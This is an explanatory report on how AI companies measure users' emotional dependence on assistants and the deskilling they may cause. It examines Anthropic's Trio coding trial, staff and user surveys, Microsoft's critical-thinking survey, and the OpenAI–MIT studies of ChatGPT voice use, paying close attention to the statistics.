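# What AI companies publish about user dependence and deskilling, and how to read their cautious findings

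## What are dependence and deskilling, and how can a company measure them?

Dependence and deskilling are two possible effects of using AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot. Dependence means relying on an assistant so much that doing without it causes distress or leaves a person unable to cope with ordinary tasks. Deskilling means losing a skill because a tool now does the work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which make these assistants, study such effects and publish some of the results. They sell the products they study and hold most of the data on how people use them.

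Researchers often blur attachment, dependence and addiction, according to a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues, which Dolan (2026) reported in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*. In psychology, attachment is a bond in which a person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, treats them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated from them. Addiction involves losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out the rest of life, or continuing it despite real harm. The 12 studies did not show either. Someone who asks a chatbot for reassurance before a job interview, for example, may not be attached or addicted to it in these senses.

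### Four effects that are easy to confuse

Emotional dependence, which OpenAI also calls emotional reliance, means relying on an assistant for comfort, company or approval. For example, a man might talk to a chatbot every evening and become distraught when the service goes down. He may still do his own accounts and write his own letters, so his distress is not evidence that his skills have declined.

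People can depend on an assistant for everyday tasks without feeling any affection for it. For example, a woman might ask it what to cook, how to answer each text message and which errand to run first, and be stuck when it is unavailable. She has lost the habit of deciding, or the confidence, but she might still plan a week of meals perfectly well if she had to. Only a test would show whether she has also lost the ability.

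Measuring deskilling requires that test, ideally on the same people before and after they started using the tool. For example, a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026 on the legal blog Inside Privacy mentions a study in which clinicians' rate of detecting tumours during colonoscopy was 6% lower after several months of working with AI assistance. This drop doesn't show that the doctors had become attached to the software or couldn't get through a day without it.

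Impaired skill formation means failing to learn a skill that one would have learned by doing the work oneself. Medical writers call it "never-skilling". *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* attributes the term, and its contrast with deskilling, to Berzin and Topol. A first-year student who hands in an assistant's code all year loses no programming skill, because she had none at the start. Her test scores may even rise slightly between September and June, so the harm shows up only when she is compared with similar students who wrote their own code.

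All four effects differ from cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work such as remembering, reasoning or drafting to a tool. Offloading is a behavior that may or may not lead to any of the four. Writers sometimes confuse offloading with its possible effects. For example, *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* gives "cognitive offloading" as another name for deskilling.

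Many of those losses did no harm. *Effects of Large Language Model–Based Offerings on the Well-Being of Students* drew on interviews in which fifteen students reported that their essay writing had declined. One interviewee compared this to a family in which the father always resisted buying an automatic car for fear of losing the skill of driving a manual, while the mother drives only automatics and cannot drive a manual. She presumably gets by without that skill. A missing skill matters if the person will need it when the tool is absent or to catch the tool's mistakes, as a pharmacist needs to be able to check a dose.

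### Four ways to measure them

The simplest method is to ask people to describe their own state or ability in a survey or interview. The resulting data is called self-report. Companies can now collect it at great scale. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer talked with Claude users in 159 countries. One of them, a lawyer in Israel who uses AI to review contracts, asked, "am I losing my ability to read by myself?" His question is good evidence that he worries, but it doesn't measure how well he reads. Kirchner also pointed out in *AI Use* that a sample made up entirely of AI users has a built-in bias. It excludes people who tried the product, disliked what it did to them and left.

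Researchers have not settled which questions measure dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026), a study with Microsoft co-authors, surveyed 290 American chatbot users aged 18 to 25. Of these, 74 agreed that they were dependent on AI, yet they did not score as dependent on existing questionnaires. Either the questionnaires miss something real or young adults use the word "dependent" more loosely than psychologists do, and the survey alone cannot show which.

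Usage data are a company's records of how much and in what way a person used its product, such as messages sent, times of day and features switched on. With these records, the company doesn't have to rely on people's memories, but they don't show why people used the product. According to *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, similar amounts of chatbot use can accompany casual enjoyment, a little extra reassurance or a central role in managing one's emotions. In Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 people, how users approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used Claude. Usage data also cover only the company's own product, so Anthropic can't tell from its usage data alone whether someone who stopped using Claude has moved to ChatGPT or given up AI.

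Companies use classifiers to learn what people talk about. A classifier is a model that labels each conversation according to a written definition, for instance of dependence. Analysts then compute the share of conversations that received the label. Anthropic labelled 1.5 million conversations for their potential to undermine users' own judgement. The labels describe only potential because a transcript seldom records what the user did next. A classifier also can't determine from a request for code whether the user could have written it unaided.

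Classifier errors matter a great deal when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 shows real dependence, and a classifier catches every one of these but also wrongly flags 1% of ordinary conversations. Out of 100,000 conversations, it will flag 100 correctly and 999 wrongly, so about ten in eleven flags are false. Missed cases have the opposite effect and lower the count, so readers need both error rates to interpret the reported rate.

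Studies based on surveys, usage data or classifiers are usually observational, meaning they record what people do without assigning it. If such a study finds that heavy users are lonelier, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have sought it out. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people to conditions by chance. The groups start out alike on average, so researchers can attribute later differences to the condition. Alongside OpenAI's own analysis of conversations, MIT Media Lab researchers ran a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 participants to test how features such as the model's personality affected loneliness and emotional dependence.

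Randomising does not make the measurements more accurate, however. The outcomes in that trial were self-reported, as in a survey. Trials are also short, while a skill may take years to fade. And randomising supports causal conclusions only about the comparison that was randomised. If researchers randomly assign people to a voice or text version and then find that the heaviest users in both groups fared worst, the finding about heavy use is still observational.

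### Analysing conversations that nobody reads

People tell assistants about their illnesses, marriages and employers, so a company that wants to study conversations has to protect users' privacy. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) introduced Anthropic's tool for doing this, originally also called Clio and now called Anthropic Insights. Claude reads the conversations, and staff see only aggregated results.

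The process starts with a sample of conversations and a fixed list of questions, which Anthropic calls facets. Claude answers each question for each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details. If a question has set answers, the software tallies them. If it is open-ended ("what task is the user working on?"), the software turns each answer into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers with similar numbers. Claude writes a title and short description for each group, or cluster, again leaving out anything private. The software discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such systems, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example. Finally, a model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

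Tamkin and colleagues relied on layers of protection and on tests, rather than on a formal mathematical guarantee of privacy, because rich text descriptions do not lend themselves to one. In 2026 Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from a set of clusters, and they identified none.

Accuracy is the harder issue for anyone studying dependence. The tool sorted 94% of 19,476 artificial chats into the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. But Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the original paper did not validate questions about a user's emotional state or the model's behaviour, and that nobody should cite the published accuracy figures for such questions. It also warns that if Claude is asked for every user's attitude to running, it will supply one even for users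 who never mentioned it, and may decide that someone who wants book recommendations prefers to sit still. The tool also tends to label things as problems, so ordinary agreement with a user can be classed as "uncritical sycophancy", which makes the product look worse. Anthropic therefore advises using set categories to estimate how common something is, and clusters to understand what each category contains.

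A badly worded question can put thousands of conversations in the wrong category. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledged that such mistakes are hard to catch because no one can go back and read the originals. Dependence develops in a person over months, but when Anthropic used this kind of analysis to study emotional conversations, it looked at clusters of separate conversations from many users and did not follow individuals over time. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) noted that this makes emotional dependence difficult to study.

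### Reading the numbers

An effect size is how large a difference or association is. For a difference between two groups, researchers often use Cohen's d:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. At 0.2, the average member of the higher group scores above about 58% of the lower group, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. The usual measure of association between two quantities, such as hours of use and loneliness, is the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1. Squaring r gives the share of variation that the two quantities have in common, so an r of 0.3 corresponds to 9%.

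A confidence interval shows how uncertain an estimate from a sample is. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 625 ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The longer break lowered loneliness by an estimated 0.10, with a p-value of 0.03. Those two figures imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19, so the data fit a reduction close to zero as well as they fit one of 0.19.

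The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were really none. When it falls below a threshold, usually 0.05, researchers call the result statistically significant. This describes the strength of the evidence, not whether the effect is big enough to matter. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave 40 developers either one hour or four to finish a programming task with AI tools. Their estimate of the share of work steps saved by the tool was 0.451 under the short deadline and 0.308 under the long one, a significant difference (p = 0.018). The share of AI-written code that developers kept was 0.152 against 0.052, nearly three times as high, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.072). Neither was the difference in self-reported mental effort, which was 3.56 against 3.63 (p = 0.881). The difference in code kept may well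 be real, with 40 people too few to confirm it. With a million conversations, even differences far too small to matter are easily significant.

### What only the company has

Academics can run their own surveys and trials. To study real conversations, they can use analyses the companies publish, which tend to address the companies' own questions, or public collections of chats, which lean towards casual use. Only the provider has the full logs and can link each conversation to an account. In principle, that link lets a company see whether someone who asked for explanations in January is asking only for finished answers by June. For its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) joined survey answers to the same people's usage data, which an outsider cannot do without its help. A company can also experiment on its product, for example by reminding a random half of users to take a break and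 comparing the two halves months later.

Companies hold the usage data needed to study dependence, so their research is worth reading even for someone who distrusts them. Little of that data gets out because, as Tamkin and colleagues wrote, providers face competitive pressure not to release it, even where release would serve the public interest. Companies have less of an advantage in studying skills. Usage logs don't show how well a person works without the assistant, so a company has to recruit people and test them, as any university could.

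## Do the companies' own studies show that AI use weakens skills?

One company experiment shows that people can learn less when an AI assistant helps them with unfamiliar work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave an assistant to a random half of a group of software developers, then tested all of them without it. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on an Anthropic fellowship. The other studies Anthropic and Microsoft have published on skills rely mostly on self-reports. None of the studies below tested whether people had lost a skill.

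### The Trio trial

The 52 developers had used Python, a common programming language, for over a year and wrote it at least weekly. All had tried AI coding tools. None had used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for asynchronous programming, which lets a program work on one task while it waits for another to finish. Trio suited the experiment because its makers designed it to be easy to use, but it involves concepts that a competent Python programmer may never have encountered.

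Of the trial's 52 participants, 29 had been coding for at least seven years and only four for three years or less, even though Anthropic called them "mostly junior" in its summary. The trial therefore provides little evidence about beginners, but the developers without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience.

Each person began with a warm-up exercise without AI, then had up to 35 minutes for two Trio tasks. In the first, they wrote a timer that prints every second while other functions run. In the second, they wrote code to retrieve records and handle missing ones. Everyone had instructions, starter code and web search. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant beside the code editor and instructions encouraging them to use it. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, not on Claude. It had access to the developer's code and would write a complete, correct answer to either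 task on request. Shen and Tamkin told everyone that a quiz would follow, but also asked them to work as fast as they could.

The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points, and participants could not use AI for it. They had to find bugs, work out what a piece of code does and explain concepts. They did not have to write code, because Shen and Tamkin didn't want people to lose points for small syntax errors. The researchers had also preregistered the marking scheme, filing it publicly before the experiment, so they could not adjust it afterwards to get a more striking result.

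The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67% (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). With a d of that size, the average person who coded by hand would outscore about 77% of the AI group. The true effect could be much smaller or larger, because each group had only 26 people.

The AI group finished in about 23 minutes, against about 25 for the group without AI, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.391). Some people in the AI group spent up to 11 minutes writing requests to the assistant. The averages may understate the time AI saved, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, whereas everyone with AI finished it. If the average counts those four at the 35-minute limit, it makes coding by hand look quicker than it was. The four also got less practice with the second task's concepts, which would have lowered their group's quiz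 score, so running out of time can't explain why that group scored higher.

Shen and Tamkin first ran four pilot studies and had trouble keeping the control group from using AI. In the first pilot, 35% of the control group used it anyway. After stricter warnings about a quarter still did, so Shen and Tamkin switched to another recruitment platform where they could check screen recordings. The last pilot, with 20 people, found a very large difference in quiz scores (d = 1.7) and a clear time saving for the AI group. But the recordings showed people without AI struggling with ordinary Python syntax unrelated to Trio. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main trial, and the differences in both quiz scores and time shrank. They had expected a smaller effect on learning, because small pilots tend to overestimate effects, and had planned the main trial around a d of 0.85.

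The scores differed most on the debugging questions and least on the code-reading ones. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. The median developer hit three errors without AI and one with it. Fixing some of these errors taught people what the quiz tested. For example, Python shows a warning when a programmer calls an asynchronous function and forgets to wait for its result. Anyone who has tracked down that warning once will probably recognise the problem again.

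This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it. Shen and Tamkin did not preregister the breakdown by question type, and each type had only a few questions. They also did not vary how many errors participants encountered. The debugging result is still the one to follow up, because people who supervise AI-written code need to be able to find its mistakes.

### Six ways of using the assistant

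Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use.

| How the developer used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only for code and used it as the answer | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
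| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Got the code first, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the developers without AI. The trial supports a causal claim about AI access in general, but it can't show that an assistant does no harm as long as people ask it to explain things.

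Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned participants to work with or without the AI assistant, so the two groups were similar on average before the tasks. Small differences remained, as expected with only 52 people. Six people in the group without AI had a perfect score on a preliminary quiz about asynchronous programming, compared with three in the AI group, while the AI group was faster in the warm-up. When Shen and Tamkin adjusted for warm-up time, the effect barely changed (d = 0.725).

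The developers chose how to use the assistant. Someone who already half understood asynchronous programming could ask a few conceptual questions and write the code alone, and would probably have done well on the quiz anyway. Someone who was lost might have pasted in the assistant's code because they saw no other way to finish. In that case, their weak grasp of the material would have led to the pasting, rather than resulted from it.

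The groups are also tiny, and the score of 86% comes from two people. Shen and Tamkin divided the six patterns into three "high-scoring" and three "low-scoring" ones according to their average quiz scores, which guarantees a difference between the two halves. Six groups this small would have different averages by luck even if the way people used the assistant made no difference.

Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that the analysis of patterns does not establish a causal link. An outside paper, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), likewise treats the comparison of patterns as descriptive, while treating the overall effect as causal. Shen and Tamkin are less careful in their own paper's abstract. They write that three of the patterns "preserve learning outcomes", which suggests that a developer could protect their learning by switching to one of them.

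That may be true, and researchers could test it by randomly giving some people an assistant that only explains and others one that only writes code. Some evidence from elsewhere suggests that the tool's design matters. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. They did the practising themselves, unlike the developers who pasted in code.

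### Failing to learn and forgetting

The Trio trial measured impaired skill formation. It could not measure deskilling, the loss of existing skills, because none of the participants knew Trio beforehand.

The quiz also came minutes after the tasks, so it measured what people had just picked up, not what they would remember a month later. The gap might close as the AI group kept using Trio and ran into problems the assistant could not solve, or it might widen if people who skipped the basics needed help with everything built on them. Anthropic wrote that the study does not resolve whether an immediate quiz predicts longer-term skill.

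The setting was artificial in other ways. Participants received a flat 150 dollars and had no reason to care about Trio afterwards. One person in the AI group wrote, "I feel like I got lazy", and another said the time limit left them less time than they wanted to understand the code. An employee who will have to maintain the code has more reason to learn it, though one with a close deadline may behave much like the people in the trial.

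The assistant was also a chat window, so developers had to describe what they wanted and move the answer into their own code. Coding agents, which edit files and run programs themselves, remove much of that work. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more for this reason, but they left testing this to future work. Many programmers no longer work the way the trial tested. Anthropic's engineers, for example, were already using an agent called Claude Code in 2025. Between February and August of that year, the longest run of actions it took without human input in an average session rose from about 10 to 21.

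### What people notice about their own skills

Those figures come from *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. For this study, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average, survey respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier.

Some of the engineers thought they were losing skills. "I am for sure atrophying in my skills as a software engineer," one said, but added that the skills could come back and were no longer needed. Others described something closer to impaired skill formation. One engineer used to explore every setting of a new tool, but now asks the AI how to use it and no longer has the answers ready when talking to teammates. Another pointed out that engineers who debug a hard problem by hand read a lot of irrelevant code and documentation, and learn how the system works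 along the way. They miss that learning when Claude goes straight to the problem. This fits Shen and Tamkin's explanation of the debugging scores.

Several engineers worried mainly about their ability to check Claude's work. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision" because supervising Claude requires coding skills that using Claude may wear away. A senior engineer said they mostly use AI when they already know what the answer should look like, which they learned by doing software engineering "the hard way". They thought someone earlier in their career would need deliberate effort to keep improving. One engineer sometimes solves a problem by hand to stay sharp, even when Claude could easily do it.

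Other staff were unworried. One said that the AI still made them think problems through and had sped up their learning in some areas. Many had taken on work outside their specialism. One engineer who normally works on server software built a complicated user interface and told the impressed designers, "Claude did this - I just prompted it." A wider range of output isn't evidence of a wider range of skills, because the engineer may have learned a lot about interfaces from the project or almost nothing.

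One engineer rejected the worry about getting rusty, saying it assumes that programming will someday go back to how it was. That argument is about whether the lost skills matter. It is fair for writing routine code by hand, but weaker for debugging, as long as people remain responsible for catching the AI's mistakes.

The interviews show that some engineers have these experiences but not how common they are, because Anthropic described the worried staff only as "some". People with strong opinions were also probably more likely to take part. Sixty-eight people answered messages in internal chat channels, 64 more replied after Anthropic contacted 207 people directly, and the interviewees were the first 53 to respond.

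The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, starts by asking for the respondent's name, so the answers were not anonymous. Anthropic warned that staff may have exaggerated how much Claude helps, since they work for the company that makes it. Such pressure would also make them less willing to say that Claude was weakening their skills, so their reports of weakened skills are more credible than their praise. These are still self-reports, and programmers can misjudge how AI affects them. Anthropic cited a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had sped them up.

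Anthropic had a version of Claude interview 80,508 Claude users, including the Israeli lawyer worried about losing the ability to read, and used classifiers to label the transcripts. A third (33%) talked about AI helping them learn, and 17% worried about what Anthropic calls cognitive atrophy, such as losing skills or thinking less critically because of over-reliance. Of those who mentioned learning, 91% had experienced or seen the benefit first-hand, and 46% of those who mentioned atrophy had seen it first-hand. This means about 30% of everyone interviewed reported first-hand evidence of learning, and about 8% reported first-hand evidence of atrophy.

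Some of the 8% of users who reported first-hand experience of atrophy may have lost no ability themselves, because Anthropic counted watching other people as first-hand experience. Teachers reported atrophy most often, at 24%, and they were presumably talking about their students.

The true share could also be higher, because the 17% includes only people who happened to bring up atrophy. The interviewer did not ask everyone whether their abilities had declined. It asked what people would want AI to do for them if they had a magic wand, whether AI had taken a step towards that, and whether AI could develop in ways that would go against their vision or values. Someone who can no longer write a letter unaided might well have answered the last question by talking about unemployment or deepfakes.

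Learning is also easier to notice than forgetting. An Indian lawyer who had feared maths since school told the interviewer about relearning trigonometry with AI, and people remember achievements like that. They rarely have such a moment when they lose an ability, unless they suddenly have to do without the tool. Self-reports can still be informative. In the Trio trial, the people who coded by hand rated their own learning higher than the AI group did, and they also scored higher on the quiz.

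The differences between occupations are hard to interpret. More than half of students had experienced learning benefits, and 16% had noticed atrophy. Among tradespeople, the figures were 45% and 4%. Anthropic suggests that AI may help most when people choose to learn something, and that schools and universities give students more reason to use it as a shortcut. One South Korean respondent described getting excellent grades by memorising the AI's answers. But some of the difference may come from who is in a position to notice a decline, since teachers read the work of many students and can compare this year's essays with those from before ChatGPT, while a plumber mostly sees his own work.

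### Less effort and less thinking

Microsoft's best-known study in this area is *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), presented at CHI, a conference on how people interact with computers. Lee was at Carnegie Mellon University and the other six authors were at Microsoft Research. They surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They asked about particular tasks, which people can recall more easily than gradual changes in themselves.

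Each participant described three real tasks. Lee and colleagues removed vague and duplicate examples, which left 936. For each task, participants answered yes or no to whether they had thought critically. They also compared how much effort six mental activities, such as recalling facts and evaluating quality, took with AI and would take without it. Finally, they used five-point scales to rate their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output.

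Participants reported thinking critically in 555 of the 936 examples, or 59%. Most also reported less effort. For understanding and organising information, 79% of the ratings were "less" or "much less" effort, compared with 55% of the ratings for evaluation.

People who were more confident in the AI less often reported thinking critically. Lee and colleagues used a logistic regression, a statistical model of yes-or-no outcomes, and found a coefficient of −0.69 for confidence in AI. Each extra point of confidence went with about half the odds of critical thinking, with the other factors held equal. If one user thinks critically about 60% of their tasks, a similar user who is one point more confident in the AI would do so for about 43%. People who were more confident in their own ability reported more critical thinking (coefficient 0.26), as did those who were more confident in evaluating the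 AI's answers (0.31).

These are sizeable associations, but Lee and colleagues state that their analysis "does not establish causation". Confidence in the AI might make people careless, or it might be reasonable, for example if someone has checked the AI's spelling corrections for a year and found them reliable. Some tasks need little critical thinking, and those may be the ones people trust AI with. Of the 319 participants, 83 gave trust in the AI as a reason for not thinking critically, 55 said that the task was trivial and 44 said that they lacked time. One sales representative had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job, a reason to skip checking that has little to do with AI's effect on thinking.

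Less effort can also mean several things. A person might do the same thinking with better support, leave the thinking to the AI, or not do it at all. Lee and colleagues noticed that some participants confused putting less effort into the task with thinking less critically about it, especially when they liked the AI's answer.

The survey is therefore evidence of cognitive offloading. Lee and colleagues did not test anyone's critical thinking or follow participants over time, so the survey can't show deskilling. They raised the possibility in their conclusion, without testing it, that AI use could lead to "diminished skill for independent problem-solving". However, thirteen participants said that they thought critically in order to build their skills. One of them studied ChatGPT's corrections to an important email and said that his later emails needed fewer.

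Much of the public heard a stronger version. 404 Media's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Makes Human Cognition “Atrophied and Unprepared”* took the quoted words in its headline from the paper's introduction, where Lee and colleagues were summarising Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about automation in general. She argued that if machines handle the routine work and leave people only the exceptions, people lose the practice they need to handle them. The argument is serious and may well apply to AI, but the survey of 319 workers did not show that it does.

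### Jobs that lose their skilled tasks

Anthropic also uses "deskilling" in a different sense. Its January 2026 Economic Index report, *Economic primitives*, estimated what would happen to jobs if workers stopped doing the tasks that people already bring to Claude (Anthropic, 2026). It concluded that the overall effect would be to "deskill jobs", because the remaining tasks need less education. The estimate does not include workers' own abilities.

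The analysis starts from O*NET, a US database that lists the tasks in each occupation. The database doesn't give the education needed for each task, so Anthropic trained a model to predict it from the task's description. The predicted average was 13.2 years of schooling for tasks across the economy and 14.4 for tasks seen in Claude conversations. If AI takes over tasks that need more schooling than average, the average for the remaining tasks must fall.

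Technical writers, for example, would lose the work of analysing developments in their field (18.7 years) and keep tasks such as drawing sketches to illustrate materials (13.6 years). Travel agents would stop planning tours but still print tickets and take payments. Property managers, by contrast, would lose routine record-keeping and spend more of their time negotiating and arranging loans, which Anthropic calls upskilling.

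A travel agent whose job shrinks to selling tickets may still be able to plan a good two-week trip to Peru. After ten years without practice she might no longer be able to, and then the deskilling of her job would have led her to lose the skill herself. The analysis doesn't measure whether workers lose skills this way.

Anthropic's calculation depends on strong assumptions, even as a forecast about jobs. It removes a task from the job if people use Claude for it, but a teacher who prepares a lecture with Claude still has to give the lecture. Years of schooling are also a rough measure of skill. Anthropic notes that its method gives a low score to an electrician's task of connecting wires to circuit breakers, which another way of measuring expertise would rate highly. Claude also succeeded less often at the more complex tasks, so workers may keep more of the difficult work than the calculation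 implies.

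## What have the companies found about emotional dependence?

OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to it. In a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, the people who chose to use ChatGPT most also reported more emotional dependence, but the trial could not show that the extra use caused it. In a 2025 study, Anthropic measured how often people bring emotional matters to Claude but left dependence for later research.

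OpenAI did not begin studying its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT until autumn 2024, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. OpenAI and the Media Lab published the results as two studies in March 2025. In one, OpenAI analysed real ChatGPT conversations and surveyed users. The other was the trial, which the Media Lab led.

### Emotional conversations on ChatGPT

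In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) looked for "affective cues" in conversations, meaning signs of empathy, affection or emotional support. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk aloud with ChatGPT in real time, because they expected speech to bring out more emotion than typing.

The study compared two groups of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode. The "power users" had each ranked in the top 1,000 for voice messages sent on at least one day of the study. The control users were a random sample of all voice users. Neither group represents people who only type to ChatGPT.

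OpenAI ran 25 classifiers over the transcripts. Five were broad, covering loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, problematic use (compulsive or otherwise unhealthy use) and possible dependence on the model for emotional validation or support. When one of these was positive, OpenAI ran the related narrower classifiers, such as one that detects whether ChatGPT called the user "honey". Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples. They consider the results good enough to describe broad patterns but not individual conversations.

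The published figures for the size of this analysis don't match. OpenAI's announcement, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), refers to "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions". In the copy of the paper on OpenAI's website, Phang and colleagues give over 4 million conversations in the abstract, but over 3 million conversations and roughly 36 million classifications in the main text. Another version of the paper has over 3 million conversations in both places. Most likely, OpenAI analysed a little over 3 million conversations, ran about twelve classifications on each, and rounded up the number of classifications for the announcement.

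Most of these conversations contained no affective cues. Power users triggered every classifier more often than control users did, and some, including the one for pet names, more than twice as often. Phang and colleagues looked closely at about 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English. Most of them triggered most classifiers rarely or never, but a small number triggered them in more than half of their conversations. This group is so small that it would barely affect an average over all users, even if everyone in it were in trouble.

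The survey found smaller differences. In November 2024, 2,333 control users and 1,743 power users answered questions such as whether they would be upset to lose access to ChatGPT for a while. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than face-to-face conversation, though only a minority of either group held these views. The survey appeared as a pop-up on the ChatGPT website, but voice mode was at first available only on phones, so heavy voice users who never opened the website could not answer.

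About 400 people both answered the survey and had mostly English conversations. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which is some evidence that the classifiers detect something real.

Phang and colleagues also tracked power users for up to three months. For each person with at least 14 days of use, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that triggered each classifier. Most of the lines were flat or falling, but a small group of users had rising ones. This is mild evidence against the idea that heavy users generally become more emotional with ChatGPT over time. However, people entered the power-user group on a day of unusually heavy use, and if that day was also unusually emotional, some decline would be expected anyway. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT's behaviour or something in the person's life, such as a divorce,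 caused the rises.

### The four-week trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the Media Lab's trial in full. The researchers gave each participant a special ChatGPT account and offered them $100 to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They recruited 2,539 people, and 981 completed the study.

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of three versions:

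- text only
- an "engaging" voice, warmer than ChatGPT's usual one
- a "neutral" voice, more distant and professional than usual

They also randomly assigned the type of conversation. Some people received a personal prompt each day, such as "Help me reflect on my most treasured memory." Others received a practical prompt, such as one about saving money, and the rest talked about whatever they liked. Combining the versions and conversation types made nine groups of about 109 people each.

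From the start of the study, participants answered questionnaires about their loneliness and how much they socialised with other people. The researchers didn't ask about emotional dependence on ChatGPT or problematic use of it until the end of week one, so the starting point for those two measures includes any attachment people formed in the first few days.

On average, participants ended the four-week trial less lonely but also socialising less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so nobody can tell whether ChatGPT caused either change. People might have socialised less over those weeks anyway, for example because of the weather. Phang and colleagues wrote that if they ran the trial again, they would add a group that didn't use a chatbot. Zhao, Wang and colleagues provide a comparison of that kind with their experiment, in which ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for two weeks.

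### What random assignment changed

Fang and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on any of the four outcomes. The revised version of their paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, states, "No significant effects were detected from experimental conditions".

The March results had looked more complicated. Phang and colleagues reported in their summary that, after adjusting for time spent using ChatGPT, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, and showed less problematic use. This advantage faded with longer use, and people who used the neutral voice for a long time socialised less than text users. People who had personal conversations were lonelier but less dependent than those who had open-ended ones.

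Adjusting for time spent is risky because people chose how long to use ChatGPT after the researchers had assigned them to a group. Suppose the engaging voice keeps lonely people talking for half an hour, while lonely people with text stop after five minutes. If researchers then compare the half-hour users in each group, they are comparing lonely voice users with less lonely text users, and they lose the benefit of random assignment. They can avoid this by comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text.

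In its March announcement, OpenAI made the stronger claim that non-personal conversations "tended to increase emotional dependence, especially with heavy usage." The revised result does not support this causal claim. OpenAI also said that the more engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text. That fits the revised result if it means only that the trial detected no harm from the more engaging voice over four weeks.

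The trial only compared versions of ChatGPT with each other, so it would have found no difference if all nine groups had become equally dependent. More than six in ten recruits did not finish the study. If people who disliked the neutral voice, for example, dropped out more often than others, the remaining groups would no longer be fully comparable.

The engaging voice produced more affective cues than the neutral one, as its instructions were meant to ensure, but users did not clearly show more emotion in response. Text replies contained more affective cues than replies in either voice.

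Before its main analysis, OpenAI ran its classifiers over 398,707 conversations, and most of the classifiers gave positive results three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when researchers assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear evidence that the voice users were more emotional. Phang and colleagues concluded that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. On their own, the observational data would have wrongly suggested that talking aloud makes people emotional.

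### What went with heavy use

Participants who used ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were assigned to. Most people stayed close to the required 140 minutes over the four weeks, but a few went far beyond it. When Phang and colleagues sorted participants into ten equal groups by total time, the heaviest users socialised significantly less by the end and reported significantly more emotional dependence and problematic use.

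This result is observational, because people chose how much to use ChatGPT. The association is also modest, with a correlation of −0.217 between time spent and change in socialising, which means they shared about 5% of their variation.

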